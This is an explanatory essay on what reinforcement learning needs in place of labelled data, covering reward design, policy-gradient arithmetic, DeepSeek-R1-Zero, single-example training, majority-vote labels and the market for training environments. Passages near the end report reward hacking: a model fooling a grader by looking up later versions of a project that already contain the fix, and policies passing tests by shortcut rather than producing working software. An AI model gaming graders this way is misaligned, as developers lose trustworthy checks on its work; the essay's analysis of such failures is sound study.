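# Reward, goal scoring and validation sets: what reinforcement learning needs in place of labelled data

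## How the learning signal differs from supervised learning

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program acts, receives a number that rates what it did, and shifts towards actions that earned higher numbers. Engineers have used it to train game-playing programs and robot controllers, and AI developers now use it on language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. Supervised learning, the more familiar branch, learns from examples labelled with the right answer. Reinforcement learning has no such answers to copy, so the rule that produces the number provides much of the guidance that answers provide in supervised learning.

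The choice between supervised and reinforcement learning depends on whether people can more easily provide examples or score results. As the computer scientists Barto and Dietterich point out in *Reinforcement Learning and its Relationship to Supervised Learning*, almost anyone can read handwriting but nobody can say exactly how, so people can provide examples even though they cannot write a specification. Few people can provide examples of master-level chess, but anyone who knows the rules can tell who won. Similarly, making the right decisions for a national power grid is very hard, but scoring the results is feasible.

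### The two set-ups

Supervised learning starts from a set of training examples, each pairing an input x with an output y, called the label. For a program that reads characters, x might be the pixels of a scanned letter and y the letter itself. In the standard theory, the inputs come from a fixed probability distribution D(x), and an unknown function f assigns the labels, perhaps with some noise, such as occasional mistakes by a human labeller. The learning algorithm searches a space of candidate functions for an h that predicts the labels of new inputs from the same distribution. A loss function L(y, h(x)) measures the error of each prediction. For classification, the simplest loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one; for predicting a quantity, it is usually the squared difference. The goal is to minimize the expected loss, Σ D(x) L(y, h(x)), so common inputs count for more than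 rare ones.

Nobody can compute that sum without knowing D, so algorithms minimise the average loss on the training examples instead. But a sufficiently complicated h can fit every training example, noise included, and still do badly on new inputs, which is called overfitting. Practitioners therefore divide their data into three parts. The algorithm learns from the training set. Developers keep the validation set out of the fitting and use it to choose between versions and settings, such as the size of a network or when to stop training. They keep the test set out of both steps and use it for a final independent estimate of performance on new inputs.

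Developers separate validation from test data because choosing between models is itself a kind of fitting. Suppose twenty versions of a classifier are each right on 80% of all inputs, and a developer scores every version on 100 validation examples. If their errors are independent, the best of the twenty will typically score about 87% by luck alone. To get an estimate near 80%, the developer has to test the chosen version on examples that played no part in the choice. Reinforcement learning uses the same split, but developers usually hold out tasks or situations instead of labelled examples. In *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, for instance, Tajwar and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to find its way through a million mazes and reserved 256 others for evaluation.

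Reinforcement learning needs a vocabulary of its own because its data come from interaction. Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the usual model. At each time step the agent, which is the learning program, receives some description of the state of its environment. The environment is whatever the agent acts on: a game, a simulator, a computer, a patient. The agent takes an action, and one step later it receives a reward, a single real number, and finds itself in a new state. The rule by which it picks actions is its policy, written π(s, a), the probability of taking action a in state s. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return, which is the sum of the rewards to come, with later ones usually counting for less:

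return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives on the tenth step adds 0.39 to the return, and at γ = 0.99 it adds 0.91. If every attempt ends after a finite number of steps, each attempt is called an episode and γ can equal 1.

In chess, the state is the board, an action is a move, and the reward is 0 until the end of the game, when it becomes 1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss. For language models, *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) treats the text so far as the state and the next token, a word or part of one, as the action. A whole response is then an episode, and in mathematics or programming the reward is often a single pass or fail at the end. The reward comes from a scorer, which may be a formula, a test suite, a learned model or a person.

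### Rating an attempt and correcting it

Barto and Dietterich explain the difference in feedback with the example of a mobile phone. A caller in an area of poor coverage walks about, watching the signal indicator or asking the other person whether the sound is better, until the caller settles on a spot or gives up. Each reading indicates only how good the current spot is, not where to stand or which way to walk, so the caller has to try other spots to learn about them. In a supervised version of the problem, the caller would have a list of example locales with the best spot marked in each.

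The phone's readings are evaluative feedback, which depends on what the learner did and covers nothing else. A label is instructive feedback, which gives the right answer whatever the learner did. *Adaptive Critics and the Basal Ganglia* (Barto, 1995) makes the same distinction for neural networks. A supervised network receives an error vector containing the size and direction of its error, which the training procedure uses to adjust the weights. Evaluative feedback sometimes gives the size of the error, but not its direction.

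Barto and Dietterich argue that a learner that has only ratings must, as a matter of logic, explore. Someone looking up "Adam Smith" in a telephone directory can stop at the first match, because the name is a property of the entry itself. A caller looking for the spot in the street with the best reception has to compare it with the others, which means trying some of the worse ones. The learner therefore has to accept some poor results to get information, and must divide its attempts between what already works and what might work better. A supervised learner does not face this conflict unless it can influence which examples it gets. Barto and Dietterich describe reinforcement learning as search combined with long-term memory. Training stores what the search found, so a caller who has found a good spot need not start the search again next time.

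The phone is an unusually easy case in one respect, because each reading concerns only the present spot. In chess, dozens of moves may come before the one informative reward, and a loss does not show which move caused it. Researchers call this the credit-assignment problem. A common remedy is a value function, a learned estimate of the expected return from each state, which gives the agent provisional feedback after each move. If a move lowers the estimate from 0.6 to 0.3, it looks bad immediately. But the agent learns these estimates from the same experience as everything else, and they can be wrong.

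Finally, there is no fixed input distribution D(x), because the learner's own behaviour determines which situations it meets. A chess policy that changes its opening meets different positions, and a policy that stops trying an action stops collecting evidence about it. Each round of training changes the policy, which changes the data for the next round. An error rate measured on situations that an earlier policy reached may therefore not hold for the current one.

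### One update in numbers

The two signals lead to different training even for a single decision with immediate feedback. Suppose a policy assigns probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 to three possible answers to a question, and the first answer is correct. Such a policy usually computes a number for each answer, called a logit (z), and converts the logits into probabilities with the softmax function, pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ). Training changes the probabilities by adjusting the logits.

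The usual supervised loss for this problem is the cross-entropy, −log p₁, which is small when the policy gives the right answer a high probability. Its slope is p₁ − 1 for the right answer's logit and pᵢ for each of the others. A step downhill therefore moves the logits in proportion to

(1 − 0.2, −0.5, −0.3) = (0.8, −0.5, −0.3).

The label yields this update every time the training procedure visits the example.

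Reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for the right answer and 0 for the others maximises the expected reward, which here is simply p₁. The policy-gradient method draws an answer from the policy, then moves the logits by the reward times the gradient of the log-probability of the answer drawn. If the draw is the first answer, the update is (0.8, −0.5, −0.3), exactly as before. If the draw is either of the others, the reward is 0 and nothing moves. Since the right answer comes up with probability 0.2, the expected update is

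0.2 × (0.8, −0.5, −0.3) = (0.16, −0.10, −0.06).

Practical versions subtract a baseline, typically the average reward, so that wrong answers also produce an update. With a baseline of 0.2, drawing the second answer produces an update of (0.04, −0.10, 0.06). This correctly lowers the second answer, but it raises the third answer, which is just as wrong, more than the right one, because the answers that were not drawn rise in proportion to their current probability. Averaged over all three possible draws, the update is still (0.16, −0.10, −0.06). The baseline makes learning less noisy but adds no information about which answer is right.

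The factor of 0.2 is an instance of a general rule. If p is the policy's probability of success on a task, the expected policy-gradient step is the gradient of p, while the supervised step is the gradient of log p, which equals the gradient of p divided by p. So the expected step in reinforcement learning on expected reward is the supervised step multiplied by p, and the reduction is greatest on tasks where the policy is least likely to succeed.

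Reinforcement learning's weaker signal is a nuisance when the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.2, but a serious problem at 0.001. At the lower probability, the supervised update to the right answer's logit rises from 0.8 to 0.999, while the expected policy-gradient update falls from 0.16 to about 0.001, a factor of 160. That expected update is an average over many attempts, and 999 in 1,000 of them earn no reward. A batch of 16 attempts has a 1.6% chance of containing even one success.

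Researchers can repair part of the loss by changing the objective. Tajwar and colleagues propose MaxRL, which sums the gradient over the successful attempts and divides by the number of successes, whereas the ordinary method divides by the number of attempts. They prove that MaxRL's expected step approaches the supervised one as the number of attempts N grows. *SERA* (2026) gives the expected step for the version that practitioners run as the supervised gradient times 1 − (1 − p)^(N−1). GRPO, another method widely used for language models, divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, and its expected step falls between those of the ordinary method and MaxRL. The table shows each expected step as a fraction of the supervised step. The GRPO figures use the true standard deviation, but a small batch gives only an estimate of it.

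| Training rule | Right answer at p = 0.2 | Right answer at p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised (cross-entropy) | 1 | 1 |
| Policy gradient on expected reward | 0.2 | 0.001 |
| GRPO, idealised | 0.5 | 0.032 |
| MaxRL, 16 attempts | 0.965 | 0.015 |
| MaxRL, 1,000 attempts | 1.0 | 0.63 |

With 16 attempts per problem, MaxRL recovers nearly all of the maximum-likelihood gradient when each attempt has a success probability of p = 0.2, but very little when p = 0.001. At p = 0.001, all 16 attempts usually fail, which leaves no successes to reweight.

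Tajwar and colleagues also made the comparison on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They trained a standard image classifier with ordinary cross-entropy, with MaxRL, and with a plain policy gradient. For MaxRL and the policy gradient, the classifier received only a 1 when its guess matched the label and a 0 otherwise. The usual version of ImageNet has a thousand classes, so a uniformly random guess is right with probability 0.001, as in the example above. Cross-entropy training improved steadily, while the plain policy gradient made no meaningful progress even with a very large number of attempts per image. MaxRL came close to cross-entropy when it had enough attempts.

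MaxRL and the plain policy gradient received the same sparse feedback, so the experiment is good evidence that weighting explains much of the gap between them. It is weaker evidence of how often the problem occurs in practice, because developers avoid starting with such sparse feedback. For example, the same researchers briefly trained the network with supervised learning before their maze experiments so that it would succeed some of the time.

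### Turning one problem into the other

A designer can turn any supervised task into a reinforcement learning task by using the loss to define a reward, with smaller losses earning larger rewards, as in the ImageNet experiment. Barto and Dietterich add that it is not clear why one would want to, since the new problem is harder because the learner receives a score instead of the available label. Developers who train language models on problems with stored reference answers do something close to this, using the answers to compute the reward.

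Reinforcement learning problems cannot in general be converted into supervised ones because, as Barto and Dietterich explain, the goals differ. Supervised learning tries to reconstruct a function f across a whole distribution of inputs, whereas reinforcement learning, in its simplest form, looks for the single input x* at which an unknown reward function R is highest. Collecting readings (x, R(x)), fitting a predictor h to them and choosing the x that h rates highest may not find x*, because a close fit does not guarantee a good choice. Suppose the true signal strengths at four spots are 1, 2, 3 and 9. A predictor that returns 1, 2, 3 and 2 has a mean squared error of 12.25 and picks the third spot. A predictor that returns 6, 7, 8 and 14 is wrong by 5 everywhere and has about twice the error, but it picks the right spot.

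The caller needs an h whose peaks lie in the right places. We can require this more directly, for example by making h rank the observed readings in their true order, but Barto and Dietterich note that such problems are no longer equivalent to supervised learning. Developers fit predictors of reward to human judgements and train against them, and the example of the four spots is a small warning that such a predictor's accuracy may not show whether its peaks are in the right places.

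Reinforcement learning algorithms can also use supervised methods. Temporal-difference learning, a standard way of fitting a value function, trains on pairs of a state and its estimated value, which resemble labelled examples. However, the algorithm computes those values from its own estimates for later states rather than receiving them from a teacher, and the mix of states changes as the policy changes.

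### Imitation, logs and filtered successes

Imitation learning does use labelled data, but the resulting policy can fail in situations the expert never encountered. In behavioural cloning, one records an expert and trains a policy by ordinary supervised methods, with each situation as an input and the expert's action as its label. Barto and Dietterich give the example of steering a car, where the recordings contain only the positions that a good driver gets into. Sooner or later the clone makes a small error and puts its right wheels on the edge of the road. From there it may slip off the road altogether, into a state for which it has no example. A clone that is right 99.99% of the time and makes ten decisions a second errs about once every 17 minutes, and a single error in the wrong place may take the car off the road.

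The ALVINN project, which taught a neural network to steer, addressed the problem by generating artificial examples of a car far out of position. A reinforcement learner encounters such positions through its own mistakes and can learn to keep away from the edge of the road. It can also outperform the expert. Human experts changed how they played certain backgammon positions after studying the policy learned by the program TD-Gammon.

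In supervised fine-tuning, developers train a language model to imitate responses written by people or by a stronger model. Several recent papers show that the gradient used for this is a policy gradient with unusual settings. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) compares it with the gradient used in reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning averages the gradient of log π over the responses in a data set, while reinforcement learning averages it over the policy's own responses, multiplying each response's gradient by its reward. *Distill Where You Fail* (2026) interprets fine-tuning on a teacher's outputs as reinforcement learning in which the teacher produces the responses and every token receives the same positive credit.

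*GFT* (2026) writes supervised fine-tuning as if the model had sampled the responses itself. The reward is 1 only when a response matches the demonstration exactly, and each match is weighted by 1/π, where π is the model's probability of producing that response. In the three-answer example the weight is 1/0.2 = 5, which cancels the factor of 0.2. At a probability of 0.001 the weight is 1,000. The algebra is correct and accounts for the first two rows of the table, but supervised fine-tuning still differs from reinforcement learning because this reward can be computed only by someone who already has the demonstration. *GFT* also calls supervised fine-tuning a sparse and high-variance form of reinforcement learning. That would be true if the learner had to wait until it happened to sample the demonstration, but in supervised fine-tuning it is given the demonstration from the start.

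Another result suggests that demonstrations can provide evaluative feedback as well as a policy to imitate. In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) prove that supervised fine-tuning is a special case of inverse Q-learning, which infers from behaviour the rewards that would explain it. They recover an implicit reward for every token from the fine-tuned model, and report that further reinforcement learning on those rewards produces a model that beats the fine-tuned one on instruction-following tests. Rewards inferred this way presumably share any gaps in the demonstrations.

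Learning from logged data, such as a hospital's records of treatments and outcomes, is harder to classify. The data set is fixed, as in supervised learning, but the feedback is evaluative because each record contains only the outcome of the treatment the patient received. All exploration ends before training begins. A learner can still estimate how a new policy would have done by using importance sampling, which weights each record by the new policy's probability of the action divided by the old policy's. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) applies this technique to language models and states the condition it depends on, that the new policy gives no probability to responses the old one could never have produced. The condition is needed because weighting the records cannot supply the outcome of an action that none of them contains.

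Logged failures can also make training unstable. An objective that rewards lowering the log-probability of a bad response can grow without limit, because the logarithm falls towards minus infinity as the probability approaches zero. When a policy draws its own samples, the bad response soon becomes rare and the pressure to lower its probability eases, but in a fixed log the response reappears on every pass. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes the catastrophic failure that can follow and the simplest fix, which is to delete the bad responses from the log. This reduces training to supervised fine-tuning weighted by reward, which is stable because the objective now has an upper limit, but it discards everything the log contained about what to avoid.

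A model can also generate its own training data. It answers many questions, a scorer discards the wrong responses, and the model is fine-tuned on the rest, after which the cycle can repeat. Methods such as STaR and ReST follow this pattern. Each training step is supervised, although nobody supplied the correct responses. *SRFT* (2025) notes that the part of reinforcement learning that raises the probability of correct responses likewise has the structure of supervised fine-tuning, except that the current policy generates the data. It also warns that such self-training quickly narrows the range of a model's outputs, which limits further exploration.

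*Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, following earlier work by Qin and Springenberg, proves that fine-tuning on filtered successes raises a lower bound on the expected reward. The proof applies the inequality u ≥ 1 + log u to the ratio of the new policy's probability to the old one's. In the three-answer example, with p as the new probability of the right answer, the bound is 0.2 × (1 + log(p/0.2)). At p = 0.2 it equals the true expected reward and has the same slope, so the first step is a policy-gradient step. At p = 0.8 the bound is only 0.48, while the true expected reward is 0.8. The bound gets looser as the policy moves further from the one that produced the samples, and drawing fresh samples tightens it again.

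The practical harm from ignoring failures is less settled. *Agent Q* (2024), a paper on training AI agents, reported that fine-tuning on filtered successes tends to do worse than standard reinforcement learning on text, particularly in reasoning, and found much the same in its own experiments. Tajwar and colleagues have since proved that when the samples come from the current policy, the average gradient over successes is exactly the supervised gradient, so the weaker results may come less from ignoring failures than from reusing old samples. Either way, the scorer determines what counts as a success, and any wrong response it passes enters the training set as a label.

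## The data reinforcement learning needs

Reinforcement learning often needs no demonstrations, which are records of the right action for each situation. This is usually what people mean when they say it needs no training data. A developer still has to supply tasks, somewhere to attempt them and a way of scoring the results. With language models, training also normally starts from a model that has already learned from a vast amount of text. Several well-known systems did without one of these inputs, but in each case another input supplied the information about what counts as success.

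### Inputs and generated experience

A developer may have to provide:

- starting situations, such as board positions, patients or, for a language model, prompts
- an environment for the policy to act in
- a scorer, with whatever it relies on, such as reference answers or a suite of tests
- recorded data, where the method uses it, such as logs of past decisions, judged comparisons between responses, or the text used for pretraining (the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict text)
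- held-out tasks for validation and testing

The policy produces experience from these inputs, in the form of games, movements or attempted solutions with their scores. Developers can get more experience by paying for more computing time, but it will contain no information about situations the policy never reaches or qualities the scorer does not measure.

| | Board game | Robot in simulation | Language model on mathematics | Coding agent | Treatment policy from hospital records |
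|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting situations | The opening position | Starting poses, objects, terrain | Questions | Code with a described bug | Recorded conditions of patients |
| Environment | The rules, run as a program | A physics simulator | Often none beyond the text itself | A computer with the code and tools | None during training |
| Scorer | Win, draw or loss under the rules | A formula, e.g. distance covered minus energy used | Comparison with a reference answer | Tests that the repaired code must pass | Recorded outcomes, converted to numbers |
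| Recorded data | None needed | Often none, sometimes demonstrations or measurements | Pretraining text | Pretraining text and code | Past treatments and results |
| Experience generated | Games against itself | Simulated movements | Attempted solutions | Commands, edits, test results | None |
| Held-out tasks | Matches against other programs | New terrain, then the real robot | New questions | New code and bugs | Records of other patients |

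The hospital policy is the only one of the five that generates no experience, because doctors cannot try out treatments on patients just to see what happens. Experience is easiest to generate for the board game, since a short program can serve as both environment and scorer.

### AlphaZero and the rules of the game

AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, is a clear example of learning without recorded data. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how it started from a neural network with random weights and no human games. The network takes a position and returns a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result. Before each move in training, the program ran 800 simulations of possible continuations, using the network to decide which lines to explore. It scored each finished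 game by the rules.

Training then moved the estimates towards the actual result of the game, and the move probabilities towards the moves the search had rated more highly. The two losses are squared error and cross-entropy, both standard in supervised learning, but the program produced all the labels itself. It played 44 million games of chess, 24 million of shogi (Japanese chess) and 21 million of Go. In a 100-game chess match against Stockfish, then a champion program, it won 28 games and drew the other 72.

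AlphaZero got its information about the goal from the rules, which it used to work out the position after each move, recognise the end of a game and score it. Silver and colleagues also list smaller pieces of knowledge they supplied. For example, they scaled the random noise that encourages exploration to the typical number of legal moves, and declared chess and shogi games drawn after a maximum length based on how long games usually last.

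Rules work so well as a scorer because they completely define success in chess. They also take little compute to run, and in self-play some games end in a win however badly both sides play, so even a random network gets informative results. Learning still depends on each game's rules. The same algorithm worked for all three games, but Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each, and each network learned only the game whose rules supplied its experience. As *Learning to Play* (2026) points out, a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

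### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and stored answers

No rulebook defines a good answer to an arbitrary question, so developers of language models need another source for the score. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero to reason without showing it any worked solutions. For each question, the model wrote 16 responses. A program compared each final answer with a stored correct one, or ran the submitted code against tests. Another rule rewarded responses that set out their reasoning and answer in the required format, but nothing scored the reasoning itself. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

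DeepSeek therefore used no demonstrations but still needed labels, since every mathematics question came with its answer. It left out proofs because their correctness is hard to determine, so the choice of scorer also limited what the model could practise. Writing tests can also require labelled data. For a collection of programming-contest problems whose official tests were not public, DeepSeek had an earlier model write candidate tests. It then used submissions known to be correct to remove faulty tests, and kept tests that exposed incorrect submissions.

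The other large input was the pretrained model. A network with random weights would write gibberish and fail practically every question, leaving nothing to reinforce. The starting model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, could already solve about one AIME problem in six. Training ran for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 responses per question, for a total of 5.3 million attempts.

R1-Zero also shows how a quality can suffer when no input covers it. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, and the reward penalized neither. For DeepSeek-R1, the version meant for users, the company added a reward for keeping to one language, thousands of examples of readable reasoning, and about 800,000 further examples for supervised fine-tuning. It also trained a reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 comparisons between responses, and another for safety on 106,000 responses marked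 safe or unsafe. An existing DeepSeek model, rather than people, judged the comparisons.

### Training on one example

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, found that a single problem with a stored answer could be enough for a large gain in accuracy. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on one problem. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same as after training on 1,209 problems.

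Training on one problem still involved many attempts. The researchers filled each batch with 128 copies of the problem and drew 8 responses to each, so the model made 1,024 attempts per step. In one of the best-performing problems, the model had to calculate the wind speed that puts a given pressure on a sail. Performance peaked after 1,860 steps of training on that problem, or about 1.9 million attempts.

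The researchers also used more data than the one problem. To find good candidates, they first trained the model on all 1,209 problems and ranked them by how much its accuracy on each had varied. Training on just one problem raised accuracy by about 30 points or more for most of the problems they tried, including some with low rankings, so the ranking mattered less than it might seem. They also reported scores from whichever saved version of the model did best on the benchmarks, so they were using the benchmark answers to help decide when to stop training.

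The sail problem is useful for finding out what the label contributed because its stored answer, 12.8, is slightly wrong. The correct speed is about 12.7. Wang and colleagues also tried several other labels. In another run, they removed the reward and kept only an entropy bonus, a term in the training objective that encourages varied output.

| Training on the sail problem | MATH500 accuracy |
|---|---|
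| No training | 36.0% |
| Stored answer, 12.8 | 74.8% |
| Better answer, 12.7 | 73.4% |
| Wrong answer that the model sometimes gives, 4 | 57.0% |
| Absurd answer, 929725 | 64.4% |
| Entropy bonus only, no reward | 63.4% |

More than two-thirds of the gain appeared with no reward. Rewarding the absurd answer worked about as well as giving no reward, presumably because the model never produced that answer and so never received a reward. Rewarding the answer 4 did worse because the model could produce it and training reinforced it. A correct or nearly correct label added about 10 points over no reward.

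Most of the mathematical knowledge must therefore have come from pretraining. The untrained model usually carried out every step of the sail problem except the final cube root, and 58% of its answers were 12.7 or 12.70. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to format, both for some of the single problems and for the full set. For instance, the untrained model's reply to one test problem ended in a repeated word and gave no final answer. Some problems, including the sail problem, produced gains beyond those from format.

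The result also depends on the model. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, from Meta, training on the sail problem raised MATH500 accuracy only from 40.8% to 45.8%, though training on the full set reached only 43.2%. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) cites work in which random and incorrect rewards could replace correct ones with models such as Qwen2.5-Math, so large gains in this family are weak evidence about how much data other models need.

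Later work has put more effort into designing the single example. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that one synthetic problem, built to combine several disciplines, improved reasoning more than naturally occurring single problems or larger data sets did. The problem's designers had to work out which skills it should exercise and then build them in.

### Tasks that the model writes itself

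Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had a language model write its own training problems. The model writes short Python programs and solves puzzles about them, while a Python interpreter supplies the answers. For example, if a program f squares a number and adds 1, one type of puzzle gives f and the input 3 and asks for the output, 10. Another gives f and the output 10 and asks for an input, and the scorer accepts either 3 or −3. A third type gives some inputs and outputs, with a short description, and asks for a program, which must also work on pairs the model has not seen.

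A proposed puzzle becomes a task only if its program runs without error, avoids certain risky packages, and gives the same output on two runs. The model also earns a reward for proposing puzzles of suitable difficulty. This reward is 0 if the model's success rate at solving the puzzle is 0 or 1, and 1 minus the success rate otherwise. Zhao and colleagues describe this as favouring moderate difficulty, but their formula gives the highest reward for the hardest puzzle that the model solves at least once. With eight attempts, one success gives a reward of 0.875 and four give 0.5.

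The version built on a 7-billion-parameter coding model raised its average score across coding and mathematics benchmarks from 40.2 to 50.4. The best comparison model, trained on 57,000 curated problems, scored 48.6. In mathematics alone, three of the four models trained on curated mathematics data did better than this version. Even so, a 15-point gain in mathematics from puzzles about code is impressive, and it is good evidence that people do not have to write the questions.

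The "zero" means that Zhao and colleagues collected no questions or answers for this training stage. They did supply a pretrained model, choose the three types of puzzle, write the rule for rewarding proposals and provide one seed program, which returns its input unchanged, though they note that the model could have started without it. The interpreter provided the standard of correctness, since it determines a program's output as exactly as the rules of chess determine checkmate. That suits puzzles about code, but an interpreter cannot determine whether an essay is persuasive or whether a program does what its user wanted.

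### Majority vote in place of answers

Another way to avoid collecting answers is to use the model's most common answer as the label. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang et al., 2025) introduced test-time reinforcement learning, in which the model answers each question 64 times. Responses that match the most common answer get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0. Each update uses 32 of the 64 responses. Training on the AIME 2024 questions without their answers raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on those questions from 12.9% to 40.2%. The model also improved on other mathematics benchmarks that it had not trained on.

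Here the information about the goal comes from the pretrained model and the designers' assumption that the most common answer is usually right. Suppose a model gives the right answer 20% of the time and spreads the rest over sixteen wrong answers at 5% each. A vote over many responses will usually pick the right answer, so the resulting label is far more reliable than a single response. Training on that label can improve the model.

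But if the errors cluster, the vote goes wrong. In the three-answer example from the previous section, the policy gave the right answer a probability of 0.2 and the wrong ones 0.5 and 0.3. A vote of 64 picks the second answer about 96% of the time. When it does, the expected update to the logits is

0.5 × (−0.2, 0.5, −0.3) = (−0.10, 0.25, −0.15),

which makes the right answer less likely and the popular wrong answer more so. The next vote will be even more lopsided.

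*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this cycle and tries to interrupt it by checking answers with external tools, which again bring in information from outside the model. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that correct answers are especially likely to be in the minority on complex problems, where answers are also hardest to collect. In the original experiments, the same Qwen model's score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 29.1% to 27.7%. According to *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the field still lacked a formal account of when such labels can be trusted. Without one, a developer needs at least some questions with known answers to check whether the vote is working on a new kind of problem.

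### How many tasks, and at what price

Published counts vary widely. The data for DeepSeek-R1's reinforcement learning included 26,000 mathematics questions, 17,000 programming problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems, along with 66,000 general prompts. These figures are approximate. R1-Zero's 10,400 steps reportedly covered its data 1.6 times, which implies about 208,000 questions, far more than the 80,000 reasoning problems listed.

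The 7-billion-parameter models in Zhao and colleagues' comparison trained on between 2,000 and 484,000 problems. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025) used 57,000 and about the simplest scorer possible, which gave 1 for a match with the reference answer and 0 for anything else. More problems did not reliably lead to better results. The model trained on 484,000 problems averaged 45.8 on the mathematics benchmarks, while one trained on 8,500 averaged 44.3. The comparison is rough because the base models and training methods differed, but the difference is small for 57 times as many problems.

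Supplying environments to the largest developers is now a business of its own, and much of it is private. Barber and Denain got information from 18 people at environment start-ups and AI companies for a newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI. In this business, a task is a prompt plus a grader, and an environment is the set of available actions and the surroundings in which they take effect. A typical coding environment contains a software project with some failing tests, and the task is to make them pass. Other environments imitate Excel, Airbnb or a Bloomberg terminal. An imitated application can support hundreds of tasks, whereas a coding environment often has just one.

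Most interviewees who discussed prices put a task at $200 to $2,000, with rare software tasks reaching $20,000. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000 to build, and one interviewee mentioned about $300,000 for a faithful copy of a product like Slack. Spread over 300 tasks, the $300,000 copy adds $1,000 to the cost of each, about as much as it costs to write the task. Exclusive rights multiply prices by four or five.

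Environments are expensive, but developers spend much more on computing. Barber and Denain cite an estimate by the company Mechanize that a developer spends about $2,400 on computing for each task, so saving a few hundred dollars on a badly made task may waste several times as much. They also cite a press report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year, and a projection of around $19 billion for OpenAI's research computing in 2026.

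Interviewees complained more about managing contractors and checking their work, and about buggy copies of websites that are useless for training, than about finding experts to write tasks. Their most common demand was for graders that a model cannot fool. In one example, a model looks up later versions of a software project, which already contain the fix. The same suppliers also provide held-out tasks, but one start-up employee estimated that demand for training environments is 10 to 20 times the demand for test environments.

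### Why developers filter tasks by difficulty

A well-made task can still be useless for a particular model. GRPO, the method DeepSeek used, compares each attempt with the others at the same question. The weight it gives to an attempt, called the advantage, is

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Suppose 4 of 16 attempts succeed and earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each success gets a normalized reward of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = 1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. Training makes the successful responses more likely and the failed ones less likely. If only one attempt succeeds, it gets 3.87 and each failure gets −0.26.

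If all 16 attempts get the same reward, whether 0 for failure or 1 for success, each reward equals the mean and every numerator is 0. The standard deviation is also 0, but implementations typically add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, so every advantage is 0. The developer has paid for 16 attempts whose rewards do not change the model.

Using a different baseline does not solve the problem. If the mean came from other tasks, 16 successes could all receive positive advantages, and training would push up all 16 responses. But a policy that always succeeds cannot raise its success rate, so these pushes average out to zero over the responses it might have drawn and only add noise. The same applies to a task the policy never solves, except that the advantages would be negative.

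Most attempts are wasted on tasks that the model almost always solves or almost always fails. If p is the chance that one attempt succeeds, a group of n attempts includes both successes and failures with probability 1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Success rate | Groups of 16 with mixed results | Groups of 64 with mixed results |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 6.2% |
| 2% | 28% | 73% |
| 5% | 56% | 96% |
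| 30% or 70% | 99.7% | nearly 100% |
| 98% | 28% | 73% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

Barber and Denain's interviewees use similar thresholds. Several wanted a success rate of at least 2 or 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. One suggested mixing tasks with success rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, because some of the tasks at 0% become solvable as the model improves. The same interviewee suggested discarding tasks at about 70%. By the formula, a task at 70% produces mixed groups as often as one at 30%, so the more likely reason for the upper limit is that the model has less left to learn from the easier task.

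A task that the model never solves can still be useful. Supervised fine-tuning needs only one good solution, so a developer can pay someone to write it. Terms in the training objective other than the reward may also have an effect. When Wang and colleagues trained a model on one problem that was too hard for it to earn rewards from, its MATH500 accuracy still rose by 9 points, apparently because of the entropy bonus.

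Filtering by success rate also catches some faulty tasks. A wrong reference answer often produces a success rate of 0%, and a test that accepts anything produces 100%. But a sound task can also have a rate of 0% because it is hard, so one founder wanted a second person to solve such tasks without seeing the answer. Success rates are less useful for detecting a grader that the model can fool only some of the time. If 30% of attempts pass by a shortcut, the task appears suitably difficult and stays in the training set.

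## The designer's goal, the reward and what the trained system pursues

In reinforcement learning, "goal" can mean what the designer wants, what the reward measures, or what the trained system pursues. For example, a company that trains a coding agent wants software that works. It sets a reward of 1 if the code passes a suite of tests and 0 if it does not. The trained policy may pursue working software, passing tests, or something else that correlated with both during training, such as code in a familiar style.

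A designer can leave out part of the goal when writing the reward. Even when the reward is correct, training can produce a policy that pursues a different goal. A better scorer fixes the first problem but may not help with the second.

### Whether a reward can express any goal

The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed in 2004 that a reward can capture any goal, as Taha recounts in *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*. In what he called the reward hypothesis, Sutton wrote that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes can be well thought of ...", where a scalar is a single number.

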